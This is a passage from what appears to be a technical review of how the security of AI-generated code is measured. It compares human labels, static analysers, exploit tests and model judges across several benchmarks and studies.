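Model judges do much better when they compare a claim with specific evidence. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge decided whether each reported finding matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on all of them, and the judge gave the same label on 48.

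*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) uses a judge to assess attempted exploits based on evidence from running them. Across all runs, the judge recognised 451 of 464 successful attempts (97.2% recall) and wrongly accepted four others (99.1% precision). In one run with 106 successes, it recognised 99, while a strict automatic rule recognised only 50. The reference labels came partly from a manual review that corrected the judge's verdicts, so the comparison isn't fully independent. Still, interpreting the results of an attack appears to be much easier for a model than predicting from the source code whether the attack would work.

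### Human labels as the reference standard

Researchers usually measure the errors of other oracles against human labels, but human reviewers also disagree with each other. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts to label the same 50 generated programs as secure or not secure. Under the study's broad definition, a program was secure if it contained no vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task.

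The experts agreed on 33 programs, or 66%. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

One expert labelled 30 of the 50 programs secure and the other only 17. They agreed on 66% of the programs, but at those rates they would agree on about 47% by chance (0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.36, far below the 0.94 in Firouzi and Ghafari's study.

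Most of the disagreement arose because one expert was stricter than the other. In 15 of the 17 disputed cases, the same expert called the program secure and the other did not. If the 50 programs had come from one model, one expert would have given it a security score of 60% and the other 34%.

Lunghi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 as a judge on these programs. It agreed with one expert on 74% of them and with the other on 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. Where the experts gave the same label, the judge matched it in 28 of 33 cases. This makes it a reasonable substitute for either expert, but it doesn't show that the judge is right about the programs on which the experts disagreed.

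More specific instructions seem to improve agreement. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program for only one CWE entry. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts used a shared checklist covering topics such as input validation and authentication, and reached a kappa of 0.79 on 300 programs. The studies used different code and reviewers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference in agreement.

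Agreement between experts and tools also varies with the type of weakness. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, experts agreed with a combination of three automated tools on 94% of programs for injection flaws, but on 78% for path traversal and 82% for authentication. The last two depend more on what the program is for, and advocates of review expect it to be most useful for weaknesses of this kind.

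Reviewers who all check for the same weakness will overlook other weaknesses, so they can agree closely and still miss flaws. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed only the patches that a scanner had flagged, which can remove false alarms but not find flaws the scanner missed.

AWS excluded disputed samples from scoring. Several reviewers examined each label without seeing one another's answers, and unresolved cases went to human review. People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no wrong labels. Excluding disputed samples produces a cleaner reference set, but it also removes some of the code that is hardest to judge.

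Expert time limits how much code people can label. Even in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, only one person read every program. Small samples also make it hard to tell how well a judge performs. GPT-5.1 agreed with one expert on 74% of 50 programs, so its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

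## Does a clean static scan mean the code is secure?

Evaluators usually count a program as secure if its scan is clean, meaning the analyser reports nothing, but few measure how often that is wrong. Firouzi and Ghafari noticed this in the papers they reviewed, where even researchers who inspected the tools' warnings by hand rarely reported how much their verdicts differed from the tools'.

Four studies have made the comparison on a larger or smaller scale. Two used human labels as the reference standard and two used exploits.

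### Static verdicts against human labels

Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 samples are Python programs that GPT-4o wrote, ten for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code before submitting it. The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the programs. CodeQL missed 66% of these insecure programs (a recall of 34%), and Semgrep missed 46% (a recall of 54%). Of the programs each tool flagged, 67% were insecure for CodeQL and 52% for Semgrep (their precision).

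The paper also states that CodeQL's verdicts matched the labels on 61% of the programs, but its other figures imply about 68%. About 421 of the programs were insecure. With a recall of 34%, CodeQL caught 143 of them and missed 278, and with a precision of 67% it also flagged about 71 secure programs, making 349 errors in total. The same calculation for Semgrep gives 63%, but the paper states 65%. The recall and precision figures fit the share of programs that each tool flagged (20% for CodeQL and 40% for Semgrep), so the mistake is probably in the agreement figures.

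Even 68% is a modest result. An oracle that called every program secure would have matched the labels on 61% of them.

GPT-4o's revisions may have made the test harder for the analysers, because a model that rereads its code can remove the obvious errors, which static rules describe best.

Dai and colleagues checked a much smaller sample by hand. It came from a version of the model Mistral 7B that had been trained to write safer code with a technique called SVEN. Of the 21 insecure programs, CodeQL found 2, Bandit found 3 and Bearer, another static analyser, found 9. Of the 21 secure programs, CodeQL flagged none, Bandit 2 and Bearer 6. (The paper's text mentions 44 cases, but every row of its table adds up to 42.) The rates are uncertain with so few programs, and CodeQL's recall on this kind of code could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

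The tools also disagreed in a larger test. Dai and colleagues ran all three on one model's answers to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 general Python tasks. CodeQL found no problems in 99% of the answers, Bandit in 75% and Bearer in 65%. CodeQL's results alone would have suggested that the model almost never wrote insecure code.

### Static verdicts against exploits

Yu and colleagues had exploit results for 28,984 generated programs that passed their functional tests in A.S.E 2.0. They also ran static queries on them with CodeQL and Joern, a tool that searches a graph of the code. The conditions favoured the analysers because each query looked for the CWE entry that the task was known to involve. An alarm counted only if the suspicious path ran through the model's code.

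| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed |
|---|---|---|
| Static alarm | 13,167 | 1,901 |
| No alarm | 8,778 | 5,138 |

The static queries and the exploits gave different verdicts on 36.8% of the programs. Using the exploit results as the reference, the static queries had a recall of 60% and a precision of 87%. The exploit succeeded against 63% of the 13,916 programs that the static queries did not flag.

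Yu and colleagues also ran the queries on each project's original code. The queries missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the patched ones. They missed 40% of the exploitable programs that models wrote, so they detected the original mistakes more reliably than the models' variations on them. Yu and colleagues give off-by-one errors in bounds checks as an example of a miss. A query for missing checks will probably find nothing if the model writes a check whose limit is one too high.

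These rates are less precise than the number of programs suggests. The programs come from 145 tasks, with up to 342 from a single task, so one weak query can cause hundreds of misses.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets and got no findings for 654 of them. They then used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to list suspected weaknesses in those files, running it five times per file. They kept the weaknesses listed in at least three runs, which left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files.

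The same model, with different instructions and tools, then wrote an attack for each suspected weakness and ran it in a container without network access. It made five separate attempts and judged the results itself. It confirmed an exploit in at least three of the five attempts for 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654 clean files. Including partly successful attacks raises the share to 14.5%.

The true share of clean files that are exploitable could be higher or lower than the 12.7% this procedure found. It could be higher because nobody attacked the 419 files in which the model flagged nothing, and because 46 of the suspected weaknesses could not be tested reliably in the container.

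It could be lower because one model both proposed the flaws and confirmed them, and no human checked its verdicts. The model confirmed all 29 of its suspicions in two categories about weak random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming them often required only showing that the program used a non-cryptographic generator, which the model could already see in the code. Such a generator is harmless unless the numbers protect something, such as a password-reset link.

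The rate also depends on the mix of files. RedCode, a dataset of risky scenarios for testing coding agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. SecurityEval, whose tasks are closest to ordinary requests for code, supplied 2. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore consider the rate too high to use as a prediction for code from realistic tasks.

### What a clean result is worth

For someone whose scan found nothing, the most useful number is the share of programs with clean scans that are insecure anyway. The table gives this share next to the insecure share of all programs in the same test. Most of the figures in the last column are calculated from the published counts and rates.

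The last three rows come from Lunghi and colleagues, who ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash from three Python benchmarks, each of which measures security differently. The table leaves out the study by Pourleyli and colleagues because most of its clean files were never tested with an attack.

| Programs and reference standard | Analyser | Insecure, all programs | Insecure, clean scans only |
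|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, human labels | CodeQL | 39% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, human labels | Semgrep | 39% | 30% |
| Mistral with SVEN, human labels | CodeQL | 50% | 48% |
| Mistral with SVEN, human labels | Bandit | 50% | 49% |
| Mistral with SVEN, human labels | Bearer | 50% | 44% |
| A.S.E 2.0, exploits | CodeQL and Joern | 76% | 63% |
| SecEvalPlus, security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 62% | 61% |
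| BaxBench, exploits | Semgrep and Bandit | 41% | 42% |
| RiskyPy, model judge | Semgrep and Bandit | 45% | 27% |

A clean scan does not mean that the code is secure. If it did, every entry in the last column would be zero. In most rows the risk is somewhat lower after a clean scan, but in the BaxBench row it is about the same. The difference is largest on RiskyPy, though only 22 of its 211 working programs had a clean scan. RiskyPy also includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so its flaws are of kinds those tools can detect.

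All these tests use tasks that invite insecure code, so the percentages are higher than they would be for everyday programs. Comparing the two columns is more informative than reading either alone.

Recall on one benchmark is also a poor guide to recall on another. With the same model and the same two analysers, Lunghi and colleagues found recall of 4% on SecEvalPlus, 32% on BaxBench and 94% on RiskyPy.

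### Why analysers miss flaws

The simplest reason a scan misses a weakness is that the tool has no rule for it. In the 1,355 files that Pourleyli and colleagues scanned, neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported any weak password hashing (CWE-916), but later attacks confirmed nine cases. Dai and colleagues also found that Bandit never reported this weakness in code where another analyser did.

However, a tool that reports nothing under one CWE number may still have a rule for that weakness under another. Neither tool reported anything under CWE-338, which covers weak random number generators, but Bandit reported cases under CWE-330, a broader entry for values that are not random enough.

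A second cause is that taint analysis depends on lists of sources and sinks. Lunghi and colleagues note that fixed lists cause both misses and false alarms because they don't reflect what an application does. Suppose a company's programmers always open files through their own function, `load_asset`, which is in a compiled library. A model that imitates the surrounding code will call `load_asset` with a file name supplied by the visitor. The query reports nothing, because its list of sinks includes `open` but not `load_asset`, and the analysis can't follow the file name into the compiled code.

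The list of accepted checks can be wrong in the same way. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that GPT-4o often presented as secure and that the static tools did not flag. The program redirects visitors to another page and uses a text pattern to restrict the destination to `example.com`. But in a web address, anything before an `@` sign is a user name, so `example.com@evil.com` leads to `evil.com`. The check is in the right place but may let this address through.

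Other flaws appear only with particular values. For example, a program might multiply an image's width by its height in 32-bit arithmetic to work out how much memory to reserve. This is harmless for almost any image, but if both dimensions are 65,536, the result wraps round to zero. The program then reserves no memory for the image and writes outside the bounds of the buffer.

*Broken by Default* (2026), a study of AI-generated code, tested analysers on errors of this sort, using 90 generated C and Python programs that a solver had proved to contain a flaw. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 2 of the 90, and CodeQL flagged none. Both detections were coincidental, because Semgrep's warnings were about `strcat`, an unsafe C function for joining strings, which happened to appear in the same programs as the overflows. CodeQL's overflow queries look for untrusted data flowing to a sensitive operation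 or for a known unsafe pattern, but don't calculate whether a multiplication can exceed its limit.

The solver selected the 90 flaws, so they are the kind that solvers find easily, and the result can't be extended to SQL injection or path traversal. Like a bounded model checker, the solver analyzes a program without running it. The misses are therefore failures of pattern and taint rules, and a deeper form of static analysis can find the same flaws.

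Missing authorisation checks are harder for any static method to detect, because the code often doesn't state who should have access. In the OpenEMR task from A.S.E 2.0, the page that amends a patient's record needed a specific permission for amendments. The only code that named this permission was in a different file, where it controlled part of the patient's summary page. The file the model had to complete contained a check for another permission, but that check affected only how the form was displayed. A rule that looked for any permission check in the file would have found that check and reported no problem.

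Such a rule can also miss operations that run in the wrong order. When Yu and colleagues gave the models the relevant code from the other file, four of the 18 answers checked the correct permission only after processing the request.

### Why analysers flag secure code

Many false alarms come from rules that match a common operation without checking whether it is safe in context, as Semgrep's pattern rule does with version B of the upload function. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) measured this effect on C and C++ code from before and after security fixes. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones, so a finding did not indicate whether the flaw was still there. Almost two-thirds of the findings came from one generic rule that matched both groups equally often. With only the rules in its security category, Semgrep still flagged 45.8% of the vulnerable cases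 and 47.0% of the fixed ones.

A rule can also contradict the task. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container so that the tests can reach it. This means listening on `0.0.0.0`, which a Semgrep rule flags. The rule makes sense for a developer testing an unfinished application on a laptop, but on BaxBench it produces the most frequent alert and penalises models for following the instructions. This helps explain why only 39% of the flagged DeepSeek applications were exploitable, compared with 41% of all its working applications.

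Some apparent false alarms may be correct. Firouzi and Ghafari found that both analysers often reported weaknesses other than the one a task was designed to provoke. The reviewers labelled only the target weakness, so nobody knows how many of the other reports were correct.

### Would better queries help?

Defenders of static analysis can reply that most of these tests use the rules that come with the tool, while a serious user would write rules for the code at hand. *QLCoder* (2025) partly supports this reply. CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of 130 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and on average only 5.5% of their findings were correct. The QLCoder system automatically writes a new CodeQL query for each vulnerability. About half of its queries found the flaw in the vulnerable version of the project and raised no false alarm on the fixed version.

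Each of those queries targets a flaw somebody has already found. Benchmark builders similarly know which weakness a task is meant to provoke, but they don't know what code the models will write, which limits how much a tailored query can achieve. Yu and colleagues' queries targeted the right CWE entry for each task, but they still did much worse on the models' programs than on the original code. Queries written for each task might do better, provided somebody tests them on many different answers and not only on the original flaw.

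Tailored queries also do nothing for a developer who wants to scan new code for flaws that nobody has anticipated.

### Would several analysers help?

Another reply is that no one should rely on a single tool. An evaluator who runs two can count a program as insecure if either tool flags it, or only if both do. Firouzi and Ghafari published recall and precision for the programs that both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged, and their figures can be used to calculate the same measures for programs that either tool flagged.

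| Program counts as insecure if | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 34% | 67% | 11% |
| Semgrep flags it | 54% | 52% | 32% |
| Both flag it | 30% | 76% | 6% |
| Either flags it | 58% | 50% | 37% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep raises recall by only four percentage points. CodeQL caught about 17 insecure programs that Semgrep had missed, but it also flagged about 31 secure programs that Semgrep had passed. About 595 programs passed both scans, and 30% of them were insecure, the same share as with Semgrep alone.

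Requiring both tools to agree makes a flag more reliable, which a developer tired of false alarms may prefer. But 70% of the insecure programs pass under this rule, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the code is secure.

A second analyser adds little when its rules are similar to the first one's. *SecDrift* (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on AI-generated Python code and counted a program as vulnerable if either tool reported anything. Bandit flagged 515 programs. Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others, so adding it changed no verdicts. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the two tools share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, such as running text as code with `eval` or loading untrusted data with the `pickle` module.

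Dai and colleagues' three analysers overlap less, and for their final scores they counted a program as secure only if none of the three flagged it. In their hand-checked sample, Bearer found 9 of the 21 insecure programs, a recall of 43%. The three together would have found at most 14 (67%), if CodeQL and Bandit found entirely different ones, and at least the same 9, if all their findings overlapped with Bearer's.

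Some developers pair an analyser with a language model that reviews its findings. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) tried this with Semgrep on 2,740 Java test cases, and the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 78% to 91%. But like the panel in *RealSec-bench*, such a filter can't recover flaws the analyser missed.

### Could the reference standard be wrong?

Defenders can also question the human verdicts used to judge the analysers. Human reviewers disagree, as Lunghi and colleagues' two experts did on a third of the programs they labelled, and some labels are debatable.

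In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller and logs the result. The generated function does this, and CodeQL reports nothing. Dai and colleagues count this as a missed command injection because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task requires running the caller's script, so CodeQL's clean result is reasonable if only an administrator can supply the script.

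However, labelling errors would have to be very common to explain all the misses. CodeQL caught about 143 of the 421 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers labelled insecure. If its true recall were 80%, only about 179 programs would really be insecure, and the reviewers would have been wrong about more than half of the programs they labelled insecure. That is unlikely because the second reviewer agreed closely with the first, although both worked under the same supervisor and may have shared some assumptions.

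The exploit results are harder to dispute. In A.S.E 2.0, 8,778 programs had no static alarm but were successfully attacked. Another 1,901 had an alarm but withstood the exploit, and these are less certain because they may contain flaws that the exploit didn't trigger. If all those alarms were correct, the static queries' precision would rise from 87% to 100%, but their recall would rise only from 60% to 63%. Errors in the exploit tests could therefore explain many of the false alarms but very few of the misses.

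## Does a failed exploit mean the code is secure?

A failed exploit shows only that this attack did not work on this program. For example, the tested exploit fails against version D of the upload function, but a visitor can still get the secret by encoding the hostile file name. A successful exploit does show that a program has a flaw, at least under the conditions of the test.

### Why the score is an upper bound

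Suppose a model answers the upload task ten times, writing versions A and B three times each and versions C and D twice each. The exploit test breaks only version A, and version C fails the functional test. Versions B and D therefore count as working and secure, so the model scores 50%, although its true secure-pass rate is 30%. If the evaluator adds the encoded name to the attacks, version D fails and the score falls to the correct 30%.

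More generally, let M be the share of outputs that the tests wrongly accept and F the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. Then

measured secure-pass rate = true secure-pass rate + M − F

If a test never flags secure code as vulnerable, its only possible error is to miss vulnerabilities, so the measured rate of secure code is an upper bound on the true rate. *AutoBaxBuilder* makes this argument for exploit tests on the grounds that they have no false positives.

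In practice F is not always zero. An exploit can report harm where there is none. A faulty functional test also lowers the score, because a program must pass it to count as working and secure. *AutoBaxBuilder* found two faulty functional tests in BaxBench. One was for a task that turns images into an animation. It read the length of each frame in milliseconds but treated the number as seconds, so almost every program that set the length correctly failed. The other test sent incorrectly formatted emails, which programs that followed the email standard rejected.

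A faulty test environment usually hides weaknesses, because an attack that cannot run there will fail even if the code is vulnerable. For example, Pourleyli and colleagues ran their attacks in containers with no network access or external services, so any flaw that needed either would have stayed hidden. They recorded 208 of their 394 suspected weaknesses as "not triggered" and warn that this does not show the weaknesses were absent.

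The upper bound still holds when exploits miss flaws, but it can be useless. If an exploit never works, every working program counts as secure. An evaluator can rule out this case by running the exploit on a program known to be vulnerable, and A.S.E 2.0 did this for every task. This check doesn't measure how many other attacks would have succeeded.

### How much a second attack finds

To measure part of this gap, Yu and colleagues sampled 40 of the 145 tasks in A.S.E 2.0 and wrote three variants of the exploit for each, for instance by encoding the hostile input differently. Of the outputs that had resisted the original exploit, 7.3% were vulnerable to at least one variant.

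If 7.3% of resistant outputs across the benchmark were flawed, the baseline secure-pass rate would drop from 12.6% to 11.7%. The correction is small, but the variants were new forms of an attack the researchers already had, aimed at the same weakness, so 7.3% is a minimum for the share of resistant outputs that contain a flaw.

Static analysis gives another estimate. Of the 7,039 working programs that resisted the original exploits, the static queries flagged 27%. Each of these alarms is either false or points to a flaw that the exploit did not trigger. If h is the share of resistant programs that are really insecure, then

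27% = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

The queries flagged 13% of the officially patched versions, which suggests a false-positive rate of 13%. They also flagged 60% of the exploitable programs written by models, which suggests a recall of 60%. With these values, h is about 30%, so nearly a third of the programs that counted as secure would be insecure.

The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The queries were less accurate on the models' programs than on the projects' original code, so they may have raised more false alarms on the models' programs. With a false-positive rate of 24%, h would be about 8%, close to the figure from the exploit variants. At 27%, every alarm could be false. To narrow the range, somebody would have to try to exploit each program in a sample of the flagged ones.

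### What counts as a demonstration

The argument for an upper bound also assumes that a "successful" exploit shows real harm. Weak random numbers are a difficult case. Suppose that a website creates its password-reset codes like this:

```python
import random

def reset_code():
    return str(random.getrandbits(32))
```

Anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from Python's `random` module can work out the generator's internal state and calculate every later output. A convincing attack would request 624 password-reset codes for the attacker's own account, request one for another user, calculate that user's code and change the password. This would show things that can't be determined from the function that generates the codes alone, such as that the attacker can see enough codes, that no other request disturbs the sequence, and that a code is enough to take over an account.

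A much weaker test would run the function and confirm that its output came from `random`, or set the generator's starting value by hand and show that the same output appears twice. Any program that uses the module would fail such a test, even a dice game, so the test provides no more information than reading the import line.

Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed all 29 of their suspected cases of weak random numbers (CWE-338 and CWE-330), often using this weaker kind of test. These cases make up 24% of the weaknesses they confirmed.

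By contrast, their rules for path traversal required the attack to reach a file outside the permitted folder, and only 7 of 35 suspected cases (20%) met that requirement. Some of the other 28 were probably false alarms. But the difference between 20% and 100% also reflects the tests' different standards of proof, so a confirmation rate that combines such categories doesn't have a clear meaning.

A test can also miss a vulnerability if it requires the exploit to succeed. If `secret.txt` is missing from the container, both version A and version B return an error when asked for `../secret.txt`. A test that checks only the reply passes both, although version A tried to open a file outside the upload folder and version B refused to.

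Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, use a similar pair of programs to argue that output alone cannot show whether a program is secure. Their system records which lines of a program run during an attack. A language model then judges whether the program defended against the attack, using the code, the output, the record of executed lines and a description of what the attack must not achieve. This can reveal a flaw even when the attack gains nothing in the test environment. However, the model can make errors of judgement that an exploit test with a fixed sign of success avoids.

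### Weaknesses that exploit tests handle badly

Some weaknesses are hard to demonstrate because the attacker needs something the test doesn't provide. For example, a website that hashes passwords with an outdated, fast function accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, just as a well-designed site does. The weakness matters only after somebody steals the database and starts guessing passwords. A test could simulate the theft, but whether the guessing succeeds depends on which password the tester chose and how long the test runs.

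BaxBench partly avoids this problem because it inspects the application's database for plain-text passwords instead of relying on an attack. This check covers only the worst form of the weakness. Because it searches for the plain password, it would miss one stored with the outdated hash function.

An exploit test can also miss secrets in source code, such as an access key written into a file, because it usually sends requests from outside. The danger comes from people who can read the repository. A text search is a more direct test if the key has a recognisable form.

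Timing flaws are hard to detect by running an exploit. Suppose a program compares an access token with the correct one character by character and stops at the first difference. A guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the difference can recover the token piece by piece. But a comparison takes far less than a millionth of a second, and other activity on the machine can delay a reply by much more. A test would need many repeated measurements, and its result could still change from run to run. The flaw is easier to find in the source code, where a reader or a static rule can check for an ordinary comparison in place of a constant-time one, such as Python's `hmac.compare_digest`.

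Missing hardening means leaving out a defence that limits the damage from some other flaw. For example, a website can mark its login cookie so that scripts in the page can't read it. Leaving out the mark only matters if an attacker finds a way to run a script in a visitor's browser. If the site has no flaw that allows this, the test has no attack to carry out. An evaluator can check the cookie's settings directly, but a missing mark doesn't prove that anybody can exploit the site.

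Resource exhaustion causes the opposite problem, since an attack often succeeds without giving much evidence that the code is insecure. BaxBench usually requires a small request to cause a large jump in memory use. The tests in *AutoBaxBuilder* often sent many requests at once, and any server needs more memory to handle more requests. It is also unclear how much memory is too much, and the defence may belong in the web server's configuration rather than in the code the model wrote. *AutoBaxBuilder* leaves resource exhaustion out of its main results for these reasons. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed this weakness more often than any other, with 27 cases. Together with weak random numbers, it accounts for 47% of their confirmed weaknesses.

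### Generating more attacks

For weaknesses that exploits can demonstrate, evaluators can tighten the upper bound by adding attacks. *AutoBaxBuilder* automates this for web applications. Several language models write working solutions to a task. One model then analyzes the task and the solutions, lists possible vulnerabilities and writes an exploit for each. In the main experiments, this model is GPT-5, which also writes some of the solutions.

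To check an exploit, the system runs it on one of the solutions, and GPT-5 judges from the code and logs whether the result is right. If it is, GPT-5 writes a second version of the solution, repairing the flaw if it was present or introducing it if it was absent. GPT-5 works from a description of the flaw and doesn't see the exploit, so it can't adapt the program to the attack. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one, and discards it after five unsuccessful rounds of revision.

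The researchers applied this method to BaxBench's 28 scenarios and compared the generated tests with those written by experts. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the programs. The generated security tests flagged more than twice as many programs as the experts' tests did. The table shows the effect on two models from 2025. For each model, the first row is for a single answer to a prompt that asked for secure code, and the second is for a coding agent.

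| Model | Works, experts' tests | Works, generated tests | Works and is secure, experts' tests | Works and is secure, generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code | 81% | 77% | 54% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 62% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5 with Codex | 74% | 75% | 59% | 57% |

The new tests lowered the secure-pass rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's single answers by 16 points, a much larger correction than the exploit variants produced in A.S.E 2.0. The difference is plausible because the system could look for other kinds of flaw, while the variants only rephrased a known attack.

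It also tried more forms of the same attack. In one scenario, the application is a service that stores and shares images. The experts used a single HTML file to test whether an attacker could upload a script in place of an image. The generated test added two SVG files, which are images that can contain scripts, and gave one a name ending in `.png`. Only 7 of 121 working applications resisted all three files.

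Testing for more kinds of attack doesn't always find more vulnerabilities. In a file-search scenario, the experts tested only for path traversal, while the system also tried to inject a command through the search text. This attack was plausible because some programs might pass that text to the operating system's search tool, but it failed against all 174 working applications.

Of 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the experts' exploits broke 164 that the generated exploits did not. Most of these misses involved passwords stored as plain text, because none of GPT-5's suggestions included looking in the database.

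In 74% of the misses, GPT-5 had considered the vulnerability, but the system discarded its exploit because the exploit did not reliably separate secure solutions from insecure ones within the five rounds. The filter for bad exploits therefore also removes some useful ones. GPT-5 had overlooked the vulnerability in only 9% of the misses.

The example solutions also affect which attacks survive. The researchers repeated the process with solutions in JavaScript and Go as well as Python, then ran all three sets of tests on the same programs. The Python-based tests flagged 4% of the working programs for accepting dangerous file uploads, the JavaScript-based tests 7% and the Go-based tests 11%.

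Four reviewers, including three *AutoBaxBuilder* authors, also examined the generated tests for 12 tasks. About 97% of their verdicts on the exploits were "sound". *AutoBaxBuilder* concludes that removing every unsound exploit would raise a model's secure-pass rate by at most 3.23 points. That limit doesn't follow, because one unsound exploit can wrongly fail every program written for its task. The system also produced a new benchmark of 40 tasks, where a single unsound exploit could affect up to 2.5% of the programs.

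The reviewers were less confident about how many flawed programs an exploit would catch, which even experts find hard to judge from the exploit. In 71% of their verdicts they expected it to catch most programs with the flaw, but they agreed with each other on this for only 23% of the exploits.

### Requiring coverage

Patir and colleagues built DualGauge-Bench, a set of 307 tasks for Python, C++ and JavaScript. Each task's functional tests must cover every requirement in its description, and its security tests must cover distinct kinds of risky behaviour. Three language models suggested the tests, and people then corrected them, removed duplicates and filled gaps. The average task has about six tests of each type.

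One task, for instance, is to write a function that reads a YAML file from a given folder. Its security tests include a file designed to run code when loaded, a request for a file outside the folder, and a small file that expands to an enormous size. A program that uses a safe YAML loader but doesn't check the path passes the first of these tests and fails the second.

Scores are much lower when a program must pass all the tests. Python programs written by GPT-5, the strongest model when tested without an agent, passed 73% of the individual security tests, but they passed every security test on only 34.5% of the tasks and every test of both types on 14.8%. Patir and colleagues also inspected ten programs that had failed to control hostile input. Nine contained a defence that looked reasonable, such as a list of forbidden strings, but did not cover the attack. A benchmark with one attack per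 task could easily have counted such programs as secure.

The true figure could be higher than 14.8%, however, because DualGauge wrongly rejects some programs. Its functional tests expect a particular output format, which the task description may not specify. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that the researchers examined, the program got the format or another interface detail wrong, not the underlying calculation.

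The model judge also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 307 test results, about half of them from security tests, and found 36 errors. The judge wrongly passed a program in 16 of these and wrongly failed one in the other 20. It was least reliable on code injection, where half of the programs it passed were insecure, though that figure comes from only six cases.

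The software that runs the programs is another source of error. It failed to execute about 11% of the tests, often because a C++ program needed a library that the container lacked. When the researchers reviewed 120 failed C++ programs by hand, they attributed 22 of the failures to missing libraries and 2 to the software itself.

Patir and colleagues describe the judge's tendency to reject secure behaviour as conservative, because it can't inflate the security results. But it can lower them considerably when a program has to pass every test. On security tests, the judge passed 86% of the results that human reviewers considered secure. If its errors were independent, a completely secure program would pass six such tests only about 40% of the time (0.86⁶). Errors on the same program probably occur together, so the true figure is likely to be higher. Still, part of the drop from 73% to 34.5%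 may come from the judge rather than from GPT-5's code.

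## Does broken code count as secure?

Version C of the upload function, which refuses every request, passes both the taint query and the exploit test. If evaluators score only security, version C gets the same score as version B.

A technique can therefore raise a model's security score by making its code useless. In the earlier example, a model answered the upload task with five copies of version A, three of version B and two of version C, which gave a security score of 50%. Suppose a technique meant to make code safer turns every copy of version A into version C. The security score rises to 100%, but the share of working answers falls from 80% to 30%, and the secure-pass rate stays at 30%. If the technique also breaks two copies of version B, the secure-pass rate drops to 10% while the security score stays at 100%.

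Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, point out that a program that returns a constant, or leaves out the requested operation, may never reach the dangerous code. In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, answered 11 Python tasks five times each, and the researchers ran security tests that attacked the running programs. Of the 55 answers, 41 resisted every attack, but 16 of those failed the functional tests, leaving 25 that were both secure and working. When the researchers put some of the tests into the prompt, more of the answers worked. The number that resisted every attack fell from 41 to 31, but the number that were also working fell only from 25 to 23, so the first count exaggerates the loss of secure, working code.

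Joint scoring requires the same program to pass both kinds of test, which removes the reward for broken code as long as version C fails the functional tests.

### Four techniques under joint scoring

Most researchers who proposed techniques for safer code used to measure security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another. A technique could do well on both sets even if few of its programs were both secure and working. Dai and colleagues tested four published techniques by measuring both properties on the same outputs. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on examples of secure and insecure code. CodeGuard+ steers the model towards secure code as it generates each word, and PromSec rewrites the prompt after each scan.

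The researchers used two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks each, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+. SecCodePLT+ is their extension of SecCodePLT, which had no functional tests. To add tests, they used a language model to generate inputs and treated the reference solutions' outputs as the correct answers. They counted a program as secure if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found no problems.

The table shows how PromSec changed two OpenAI models' results on BigCodeBench. The last row is the secure-pass rate divided by the share of programs that work.

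| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with PromSec | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit finds nothing | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Bearer finds nothing | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| Passes every functional test | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Secure-pass rate | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| Secure, among programs that work | 63% | 77% | 62% | 77% |

PromSec made GPT-3.5's code about nine points safer when measured by Bandit or Bearer alone, but it also broke so many programs that the secure-pass rate fell by about a quarter. Using PromSec with an unfamiliar model can't explain the drop, because its developers had used GPT-3.5 in their own evaluation.

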